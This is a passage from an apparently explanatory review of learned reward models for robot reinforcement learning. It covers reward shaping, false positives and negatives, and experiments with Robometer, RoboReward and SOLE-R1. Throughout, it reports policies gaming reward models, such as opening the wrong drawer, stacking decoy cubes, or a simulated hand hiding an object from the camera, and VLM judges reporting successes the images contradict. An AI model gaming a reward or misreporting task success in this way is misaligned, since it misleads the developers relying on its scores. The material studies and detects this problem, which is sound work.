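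On executions from the drawer task, Robometer's success test fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, so opening the wrong drawer stopped the penalties more reliably than opening the right one. Missed successes also do harm, because the robot has to keep moving after it has finished and may undo its work.

### When shaping protects against a wrong score

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning toward a goal, can easily change which policy is best. In an example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), a robot footballer gets a bonus for reaching the ball and may collect so many bonuses that scoring a goal no longer matters.

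Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the task reward

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

The optimal policies are then exactly those that were optimal for the task reward alone. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of shaping guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

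The reason is a cancellation. Over an execution of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the developer sets the potential to zero when the execution ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the robot's starting state, so it cannot change how policies rank.

This works even if the potential is badly wrong. Let $\Phi$ be a progress score that starts at 0 and reaches 0.9 for the right drawer and 0.95 for the wrong one, with no discounting. Setting the final potential to zero makes the shaping rewards sum to zero over the execution, whichever drawer the robot opens. Only the task reward remains, which is 1 for the right drawer and 0 for the wrong one. If the developer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the robot keeps 0.95 in shaping reward for opening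 the wrong drawer, so errors in the potential again affect its total reward.

The protection comes entirely from the task reward. Without one, correctly shaped rewards add up to the same total for every policy, so there is nothing to learn. The theorem therefore offers no protection when a progress model is the only reward.

*Event2Reward* fits the theorem well. It adds a shaping term, $w[\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t]$ with an adjustable weight $w$, to the environment's reward for completing the task. If that completion reward is correct and the end of each execution is handled properly, errors in $p_t$ don't change the best policy. They can still slow learning, so a training run of limited length may not find that policy. For example, a robot that keeps getting early rewards for reaching toward the wrong drawer may take a long time to discover the right one.

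*Robo-Dopamine* uses the same shaping but also takes its task reward from the reward model, counting the task as complete when predicted progress reaches 0.95. As the paper claims, the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that policy is optimal for the automated completion test and not necessarily for the task. A policy that opens the wrong drawer could be optimal if the model scores the result 0.96.

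When the developers replaced the shaping with plain change in progress, average success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and they report that the robot settled in states that were good enough. This is strong evidence that shaping helps against stagnation, but not that it protects against false positives, because both versions used the same reward model.

### False positives and false negatives

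In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A false positive rewards a failure, so the policy keeps returning to it. If the model fails to reward one success, the policy can still learn from others that the model recognises.

The reweighting formula gives the same answer. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of every 100 executions and is trained at $\beta=0.1$, with rewards of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure. If the reward model makes no errors, training ends at 99.7% success. If it scores five of the 10 successes as failures, training still ends at 99.4%. If it scores five of the 90 failures as successes, training ends at 67%, and nearly all the other executions are the failures it wrongly scored as successes.

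Lin and colleagues compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a simulated arm that had to move its hand to a target. They randomly turned some negative rewards into positive ones (false positives), or some positive rewards into negative ones (false negatives). The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased.

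This result arises partly because early successes are rare, so there are far more negative rewards to flip than positive ones. On average, random flips of either kind reduce the reward gap between success and failure by the same amount. If $f$ is the false-positive rate and $g$ the false-negative rate, a success earns $1-g$ on average and a failure earns $f$, so the gap is $1-f-g$. Success still earns more as long as $f+g<1$. A reward model that always accepts the wrong drawer is a worse problem, because averaging over more executions doesn't remove the error.

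In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of false positives and false negatives in video games and a simulated navigation task. Their reward models, built on image–text and video–text networks, measured how similar an agent's behaviour was to a written instruction. They also built artificial reward models that made only one kind of error, and false positives reduced the agents' final scores more than false negatives did.

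Agents trained with the learned reward models often did worse than agents rewarded only for seeing something new. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they tended to repeat easy actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder ones that needed good timing. A reward with many false positives can therefore be worse than no task-related reward. The models in these experiments are older and simpler than Robometer or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the results don't show how often current reward models make such errors.

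Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that treats the learned reward as an estimate of future reward. Overestimates, but not underestimates, raise the upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. A higher limit doesn't mean the policy will be worse, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

False negatives become serious when successes are rare. If a run contains about five successes and the detector misses 90% of successes, the starting policy has a 60% chance of never being rewarded for a real success. Its only rewards then come from false positives, if there are any, so training can reinforce only failures that the detector mistakes for successes.

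Lin and colleagues show that a robot can learn despite an extreme false-negative rate if positive rewards come from another source. Their method rewards the robot only if its observation matches a goal image exactly, which rules out false positives but rejects nearly every real success. To obtain positive examples, they relabel old experience as though the image the robot reached had been its goal. A simulated robot trained this way learned to push a rope into a requested shape about as well as one whose rewards used the rope's true position. The method needs a task in which any outcome can serve as a goal, so it doesn't directly apply to a detector that judges one written instruction.

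Developers can reduce a success detector's false positives by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more real successes. Guo and colleagues added a threshold to Qwen3-VL so that an execution counted as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled executions, this produced far fewer false positives than a simple yes-or-no answer. Missing some successes to avoid false positives is usually worthwhile for a policy that already succeeds fairly often, but it is riskier for one that has barely started to succeed. A higher threshold removes only the false positives that the model is unsure about. If the model assigns 0.95 to executions with the wrong drawer and 0.9 to those with the right one, raising the threshold rejects the successes first.

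## What happens when robots train on learned rewards

To find out whether current reward models do this kind of damage, researchers have to train policies on them and compare predicted success with real success. They first ran such tests on much smaller reward models.

### Earlier evidence

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The clips normally came from the policy in training, so people kept judging its latest behaviour. In one variant, the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start of training, and a program, rather than people, chose the better clip in each pair using the true reward. Policies trained on the resulting learned reward sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to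 score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into situations that the early clips did not cover.

An OpenAI blog post about the same project describes a different failure. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people judging the clips could not tell how far away the hand was, so the researchers added lines to the scene as depth cues. This reward model had learned from wrong labels, so more judgements of the same video would not have corrected it.

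In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside one policy, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy sometimes failed even though the original had done well. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and on which executions the reward model had learned from. This result is relevant to SOLE-R1, RoboReward and Robometer because developers train these models once and then apply them, frozen, to new policies.

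In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that made almost no errors on held-out comparisons but still produced poor policies. Policy training led to behaviour unlike the data the reward models were trained on, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. Noisy preferences, missing information about the scene, and irrelevant features that correlated with success made the problem worse.

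These studies used small networks, mostly in simple simulations. They establish that the problem exists, but they can't show how large it is for reward models built on VLMs.

### SOLE-R1 and policies that start at random

Schroeder and colleagues tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks in four simulators and on real Franka arms. Each policy started with random actions and no demonstrations. Its reward at every step was the reward model's progress score, scaled and clipped to a fixed range. They used the true outcome of each attempt only for evaluation.

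Policies trained on rewards from SOLE-R1 succeeded in at least half of their attempts on 24 tasks. Those trained on rewards from GPT-5 did so on seven tasks, and those trained on rewards from Gemini on five. Specialised reward models that give scores without written reasoning, including Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND, had almost no success outside Meta-World, a simulator of short tabletop tasks. Within Meta-World, they exceeded a 40% success rate on four tasks.

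The simulated results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, but each real-robot result comes from a single run. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, so a robot that picked up a can and then dropped it still succeeded. The same rule applied to every reward model, so it should not favour SOLE-R1, but it makes the success rates higher than a stricter test would.

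The real tasks were also set up to make exploration easier. In three of them, the robot moved within a cube 20 cm wide with its gripper at a fixed angle, and one only required touching a strawberry. The system carried out about 1,500 actions an hour, and the SOLE-R1 runs ended after two hours, or roughly 150 attempts of 20 actions each. A random policy in a larger workspace might not have touched the strawberry often enough to learn anything.

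For each task, the policies shared a learning algorithm and a starting point, so the comparison isolates the source of the reward fairly well. But the reward models received different inputs. On the real robot, SOLE-R1 received images from the shoulder and wrist cameras and scored all 20 frames. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro received only the shoulder view and scored ten frames, partly because they took about eight to nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1.

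Giving the general-purpose VLMs only the external camera view was reasonable, because it worked best of the several combinations of views and frames that Schroeder and colleagues had tried with them on ten simple Meta-World tasks. The comparison is therefore between complete reward systems, each with inputs that suited it, and does not show how much of SOLE-R1's advantage comes from its reasoning rather than its extra view or its speed.

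SOLE-R1 was less effective at steering a pretrained policy. In a long task in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction, training on its rewards raised a VLA's success rate from 2% to a median of 12%. Training on a reward for success alone achieved nothing.

### Reward hacking and weak signal

A policy can fail because it found behaviour that the reward model overrates, or because the rewards gave it too little guidance. Schroeder and colleagues separate these cases by plotting each trained policy's perceived success against its true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score the reward model predicts in an attempt, and true success is the highest true reward the policy reaches in an attempt, both averaged over attempts.

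| | Low true success | High true success |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived success** | Reward hacking | The policy has learned the task |
| **Low perceived success** | Weak signal | The reward model underrates a good policy |

Suppose a policy is trained to open a drawer. If it ends every attempt with its gripper pressed against the front of the closed drawer, and the reward model scores this at 0.9, the failure is reward hacking. If the gripper instead drifts near the handle and never scores above 0.15, the reward signal was too weak. A developer who sees only the predicted scores would notice the second problem but mistake the first for success.

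GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER failed mainly through reward hacking. SOLE-R1's failures were more often due to a weak signal. Policies hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle while the predicted progress stayed low. RoboReward is not in the plot because it grades whole executions.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 executions by hand and assigned each failure one main error.

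| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a contact or a change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that usually accompany success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

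The general-purpose VLMs most often erred by reporting success against the evidence. For example, they treated an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted. People made a similar error about the simulated hand in 2017. SOLE-R1 more often missed real events, such as a latch releasing between two scored frames. It also tended to give low scores when it could not determine whether the gripper was holding an object. These low scores protect against reward hacking, but the policy then gets no credit for a grasp that it needs to learn.

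The plot is imperfect evidence of reward hacking. Perceived success depends on the highest score in an attempt, so a noisy reward model can look hacked even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit its errors. For example, if each frame independently has a 5% chance of wrongly getting a high score, about 64% of 20-frame attempts will contain at least one such frame. Stronger evidence would be perceived success rising during training while true success stays flat, but the plot shows only the final policies.

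A weak reward signal is also hard to distinguish from poor exploration. If the robot never touches the handle, even a perfect reward model would give it a low progress score. Schroeder and colleagues point out that in many of these failures, the predicted rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. But when a robot makes no progress, its true reward is nearly constant, and almost any prediction would correlate poorly with it. Training the same policy on the simulator's own reward would help to settle this, because if that also failed, the reward model would not be the cause.

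The experiments with altered versions of SOLE-R1 are better evidence that the reward model affects how a policy fails, because they kept the base model, learning algorithm and tasks the same. Without written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier, and weak signal caused more failures. Removing either the general training on spatial relations and changes between images or the simulated non-expert executions increased reward hacking. A policy could then score well by partly hiding an object from the camera.

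### RoboReward and human-given rewards

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the reward's form. They used three simulated manipulation tasks from Robomimic and started from a policy pretrained on demonstrations. The learning algorithm was diffusion steering, as in the Robometer experiments with $\pi_0$. They trained a VLM to predict one of three rewards from video: success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five grades.

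Over three seeds, both progress rewards trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal did. The learned success-or-failure reward was much worse. The true signal was also yes-or-no, so the format itself was not the problem. A likelier explanation is that mistakes do more harm in this format, because a wrong yes gives a failed attempt the full reward, whereas an error on a five-point scale may be only one grade.

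Lee and colleagues then tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies. As reward models, they used the original VLM and versions saved at different stages of its training, and they measured each one's average error on held-out executions. Across the three tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it was 0.83.

This supports using benchmarks to choose between reward models, and it helps balance the worst-case theorems about average error. However, these reward models differed mainly in how long they had trained, so most kinds of error probably shrank together. The experiment does not compare models with the same average error but different kinds of mistakes, which could lead to very different policies.

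For the real-robot experiment, Lee and colleagues used a WidowX arm and a policy pretrained on many tasks. The experiment had two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and opening a drawer. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with up to 70 steps per attempt, and the policy received a reward only at the end of an attempt. The reward came from a person, the larger RoboReward model (8B) or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

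| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot learned both tasks with human-given rewards, so the starting policy, the algorithm and the amount of exploration were sufficient. If another run does worse, the reward is the most likely cause. Human rewards added 70 percentage points on the monkey task and 80 on the drawer task, while RoboReward added 45 and 70.

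The comparison is still imperfect because the person gave a 1 or a 0 while the models gave grades from 1 to 5. Each success rate also comes from only 20 trials. On the monkey task, the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 73% for RoboReward and 51% to 91% for the person, so their difference could be due to chance. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is clearer, especially on the monkey task. These intervals account only for chance variation in the evaluation trials. A second training run with the same reward might produce a very different success rate.

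Lee and colleagues note that the reward model with the lower error on their benchmark also produced the better policies. With only two reward models, that would happen half the time by chance. RoboReward's training data also included several thousand examples from a WidowX arm, the type of robot used in the test, although neither test task was among them.

Some of Gemini's mistakes help explain its poor results. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and fell to one side, leaving the drawer closed, but Gemini gave the attempt the top grade. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It gave only a 2 to another attempt in which the drawer did open. It also gave the top grade when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

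A policy trained on these grades receives reward for some failures and too little for some successes. The success rates do not show which error did more harm. Determining that would require the grades Gemini gave to the final policies, which could then be placed on a plot like the one for SOLE-R1. High grades for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would indicate reward hacking, and low grades would indicate a weak reward signal.

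### Robometer and executions that only looked finished

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also began with a simulated test that varied only the reward model. They trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave in LIBERO, with five seeds for each reward. They compared three versions of Robometer: one trained on successes with only time labels, one on the same successes with comparisons added, and one on a larger set that also included failures. Policies trained with the third version learned fastest, needing a quarter to half as many steps as policies rewarded only for success.

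These two tasks were chosen because a policy rewarded only for success eventually learns them almost perfectly. The test is therefore a good measure of learning speed, but it provides little evidence about reward hacking, which is more likely on tasks where real success is rare and a failure that looks like success is easy to reach.

The main real-robot experiment used the bowl task, on which $\pi_0$ started at a 20% success rate. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy trained on Robometer succeeded in 85% of 20 trials. The policy trained on the smaller RoboReward model (4B) succeeded in 55%. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

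The record of what each model rewarded is stronger evidence than the final success rates. Of RoboReward's 51 success verdicts, 45 were false, mostly for wrong-object failures, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. Those 18 successes, together with the progress scores, were apparently enough to turn a poor policy into a good one. But 18 correct verdicts are still compatible with a false-verdict rate as high as 15%. The published counts also leave out successes that the models missed, so a model that rarely reports success would look better than it should.

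The policy trained with RoboReward improved, which is surprising because about nine in ten of RoboReward's positive verdicts were wrong. The policy also received a reward for predicted progress, which may have helped even when the verdict did not. Steering may also have helped, because it limits the policy to movements that $\pi_0$ can generate, so training had less freedom to develop the rewarded failures further.

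How Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used RoboReward probably contributed to its errors. Lee and colleagues had it grade each attempt once, at the end. In the bowl experiment, it also had to decide when an attempt was over, so it could grade the same attempt repeatedly, and a single wrong 5 would end the attempt. If a detector is wrong on 2% of its checks and runs 30 times during an attempt, with independent errors, it will wrongly report success in 45% of failed attempts. A model that grades finished attempts adequately can therefore still be poor at deciding when to stop one.

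False verdicts did more harm in a longer task, where the robot had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on. Once the reward model classified the corn as in the pot, the instruction switched to putting the lid on. Leaving aside the progress score, the policy lost two points per step during the corn stage and one during the lid stage. A false verdict that the corn was in the pot therefore halved this penalty immediately, even though the robot could no longer complete the task properly.

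Training on Robometer raised success on this task from 20% to 70%, while training on RoboReward left it at 20%. This gap is too large to be explained by chance in 20 trials. RoboReward often gave top grades when the corn had landed near the pot, and the policy trained on it often dropped the corn around the dish rack. $\pi_0$ already tended to miss the pot, so training on RoboReward may have made this failure more common or just failed to remove it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues do not report how often it happened before and after training.

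They also trained policies on fixed collections of recorded attempts, so exploration couldn't affect the comparison. On a low-cost SO-101 arm, one collection contained 30 successes and 45 failures at putting bread in an oven. Another came from a cluttered table and had 20 successes and 15 failures for each of three tasks. Every policy learned from the same attempts, with rewards from Robometer, from RoboReward or for final success alone. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as the best alternative, while those trained with RoboReward did about as well as those rewarded only for final success.

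Learning from a fixed dataset is a safer use of a learned reward than online training, because the policy cannot produce more of the failures that score well. It also tests something different. Robometer did better than correct labels for final success, which contain no false positives, so its advantage must come largely from its feedback during the attempt rather than from better judgement of the outcome.

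### The same reward models in different experiments

Each of these teams found that its own reward model worked best. This could happen without biased measurements, since developers naturally choose tasks and settings that suit the system they are building. But the results for the two models that appear in more than one paper show that it makes the rankings hard to combine.

| Experiment | Starting policy | RoboReward | Robometer |
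|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues, 40 tasks | Random | Near zero outside Meta-World | Near zero outside Meta-World |
| Lee and colleagues, monkey and drawer | Pretrained | 5% to 50%, 10% to 80% (8B) | Not tested |
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, bowl and corn | Pretrained | 20% to 55%, 20% to 20% (4B) | 20% to 85%, 20% to 70% |

Both models help some pretrained policies but barely help most random ones. A pretrained policy already succeeds occasionally, and its attempts look more like the executions in the reward model's training data. A random policy needs the reward model to recognise very small steps toward the goal, in behaviour that no demonstration contains. These results are consistent with unfamiliar behaviour being harder to score, but the experiments also differ in their robots, tasks and algorithms, so they can't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

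The starting policy cannot explain every difference in results. Two experiments used Robometer to train a random policy to close a microwave in LIBERO. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that it sped up learning, whereas Schroeder and colleagues report near-zero success with it throughout LIBERO. In the successful experiment, Robometer had been trained only on LIBERO data, and the policy received image features from a pretrained vision network. Schroeder and colleagues' policies had to learn to interpret images from scratch. The published results do not show which of these differences mattered, or whether something else was the cause, such as how each team converted scores into rewards.

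Results such as 85% or 24 out of 40 therefore depend on the starting policy, the algorithm, the rule for ending attempts and the set of tasks, as well as the reward model. To isolate the reward model's effect, an experiment should hold the other factors constant, give every model inputs that suit it, repeat the training and include a run with correct rewards. Lee and colleagues' real-robot comparison included correct rewards but had few trials. The simulated comparisons used several seeds, but most of their tasks were short and simple.

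Final success rates also don't show how a policy failed, and better statistics would not fix this. The RoboReward policy in the bowl experiment failed in nine of its 20 trials. It could have collided with the dish rack, a problem training had not yet eliminated, or picked up the wrong object without hesitation, which training may have taught it to do. The success rate is 55% either way, so distinguishing these cases requires counting each kind of failure before, during and after training.

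## When success and wrong-object failures rise together

In the middle-drawer task, Luo and colleagues counted each kind of outcome before and after training on Robometer's scores. The training increased both successes and wrong-object failures by about the same amount.

### The same policy with different rewards

The policies are diffusion policies, networks that refine random noise into a short sequence of arm movements over several steps. In each execution, the policy makes 75 decisions over 300 simulator steps. In the main experiment, the only reward is the success probability from a frozen Robometer. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts all 252 million parameters of the part of the network that refines the noise.

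The reward model never receives the drawer positions that determine the outcome labels, so a scoring error cannot affect the count of failures.

Each learned reward has a control with the same starting policy, algorithm and number of executions. The control's reward is how far the middle drawer is open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. If wrong-object failures rise equally under both rewards, the algorithm or the task could be responsible, but if they rise only under the learned reward, that reward is the cause.

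The main starting policy had learned from 167 demonstrations, without any reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues tried it on 12 drawer layouts and chose one on which it sometimes succeeded. On that layout, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of executions and produced wrong-object failures in 14.1%. They tested it again after further training, using the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
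|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policies trained on Robometer ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures, compared with 31% and 16% for the control. A developer without the control would have seen the success rate and the Robometer score both improve.

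The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues added three more runs with each of the two rewards. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight control runs. If the reward made no difference, a separation this complete would occur about twice in 10,000 experiments. The two groups of policies had also moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the difference is not explained by the Robometer policies having changed more overall.

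Counting only failures understates the problem, because a robot that opens both drawers counts as successful. Across the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from attempts in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. With the control, success rose by 14.5 points, and only 3.7 of those points involved the upper drawer.

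The RoboReward result is notable because Lee and colleagues trained the model on videos paired with instructions the robot had not carried out. Their drawer experiment on a real robot could not have revealed this failure, because the instruction to pull the drawer out did not specify which drawer.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with another starting policy and drawer layout. The policy started with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Training with Robometer raised successes by 8.4 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. A control that rewarded each increase in completion raised successes by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. The starting policy was less clean in this experiment because its earlier training had used scores from both RoboReward and Robometer.

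Repeating the same starting conditions shows where the new wrong-object failures came from. Over 2,560 before-and-after comparisons, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mostly replaced executions in which little had happened, as the reweighting formula predicts for weak optimisation.

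### Trials on a real cabinet

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies from the main experiment on a Franka arm without further training. The real cabinet matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row below covers 120 trials. For the trained policies, these are 40 trials from each of three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
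| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training raised the wrong-object failure rate by 14.2 percentage points over the control, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the increase is uncertain, but its direction is fairly secure. Each Robometer run had at least nine wrong-object failures in 40 trials, and no control run had more than five. Luo and colleagues also chose this comparison before the first trial and randomized the order of the policies within each round, which protects against gradual changes in the set-up.

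The evidence that success also rose on the real robot is weaker. The gain after Robometer training was 6.7 points, with a margin of 9.2 points either way.

All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but not what training on real camera images would do. Robometer's scores on the real videos suggest a similar risk, however. For the untrained policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10. The first two averages come from only 10 failures and 13 successes, so their order could easily change with more trials.

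### Why Robometer looked accurate

Before training, a developer would probably check how well the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

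On the starting policy's 512 executions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for distinguishing successes from all failures, but only 0.539 for distinguishing them from wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Let $A_W$ be the AUROC against wrong-object failures, $A_N$ the AUROC against other failures, and $\lambda$ the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Then

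$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_W+(1-\lambda)A_N.$$

The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with $A_N=0.914$. The formula gives an overall AUROC of $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.850$. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

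The mean scores explain the effect of training better. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all executions. Both drawer outcomes scored far above the overall average, so the reweighting formula predicts that both should become more common.

The drawer results are compatible with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and policy success, since success rose. But the results also show that success can be an incomplete measure of a reward model's effect, and that an accuracy figure can depend mostly on failures that are easy to recognise.

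### Stronger optimisation

Robometer sometimes scored executions with the wrong drawer above those with the right one. Luo and colleagues used it to score 20,992 executions from the second starting policy and its trained versions. The average score was 0.70 for wrong-object failures and 0.65 for successes, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions were wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

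If wrong-object failures score highest, strong optimisation should eventually reduce success. Luo and colleagues observed this with a more limited method that left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 executions, while successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that a developer monitoring the success rate would have noticed.

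Training in the selector experiments did not always amplify wrong-object failures, which clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs across the drawer task and a cube-stacking task. They did so in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that measures how well the final image matches the instruction. With LIV, they clearly increased in all four stacking runs where the other cube was blue, so no reward model avoided the problem on every task.

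### Predictions for stacking cubes

In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. In a wrong-object failure, the robot stacks the decoy instead. The starting policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it usually chose a cube by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped two similarly coloured cubes, the policy mostly still took the cube from the same place.

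Robometer's scores also depended on position. These are its mean scores for completed stacks when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target:

| Cube on the block | Taken from first position | Taken from second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A policy that chooses by position can gain more reward by switching to the second position than by learning to tell the cubes apart. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this pattern to make a prediction for each of three placements.

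They predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common when the target was first and the near-red decoy second. They predicted no amplification when the two cubes were swapped, because the preferred position then held the target. They also predicted none in the remaining placement, where the target was first and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy from the second position a mean score of only 0.17. Because the policy made a single choice of position for both colours, the low scores for blue should make it less likely to use the second position at all.

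All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of executions, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two placements, Robometer training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero and raised task success to 88% and 84%.

The first two placements differed only in the cubes' positions, but the same reward model and algorithm produced a serious failure in one and not in the other, depending on where the target lay. A developer who tested only the safe placement could wrongly conclude that Robometer distinguishes the two shades of red.

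### A check before training

The method behind these predictions needs only executions from the untrained policy:

1. Run the starting policy under the conditions planned for evaluation. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 in a full training run.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos.
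3. Score every execution with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the executions they could replace. If the wrong-object mean is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

The comparison group for the drawer task is all executions. For stacking, it is successful stacks, because the policy mainly swaps one cube for the other.

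Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine experiments. The "re-rendered" rows use a modified reward in which the frames show unnamed objects back in their starting positions.

| Experiment | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, comparison group | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase* | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% to 26% |
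| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase* | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
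| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% to 0% |

*Luo and colleagues made these two predictions after training.

The check predicted the result correctly in all nine cases, if "no increase" means no more wrong-object failures than under the true reward. The small rise in the re-rendered drawer row doesn't count as an increase because the control rose by the same amount. Seven of the predictions were made before training, which makes them much better evidence than explanations fitted afterwards. But the nine cases are not independent, because they come from two tasks, all but one of the rewards rely on Robometer, and several experiments share a starting policy.

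The prediction also depends on the choice of comparison group. In the stacking placement with the target second, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52, above the mean of 0.34 for all executions. A developer who compared them with all executions, as on the drawer task, would have predicted an increase in these failures, but training eliminated them. The same comparison would also have wrongly predicted an increase for the placement with two decoy colours. Luo and colleagues chose the right group because they had swapped the cubes and found out how the policy selected them. Other tasks may not have such a simple test.

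The check also requires a developer to name the failure in advance. A developer who labels executions only as successes or failures cannot compare the scores of wrong-object failures with those of other executions. A failure absent from a few hundred initial executions may still appear during 5,040 training executions, and the check will have no score for it.

The size of a change is harder to predict than its direction. After Luo and colleagues matched the reweighting formula to the measured gain in reward, it predicted that training with Robometer from the main starting policy would increase wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The actual increase over all eight runs was 10.2 points. When true completion was the reward, the formula predicted a fall of 2.5 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points. Luo and colleagues attribute such gaps to fine-tuning, which can create behaviour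 that the starting policy never produced.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

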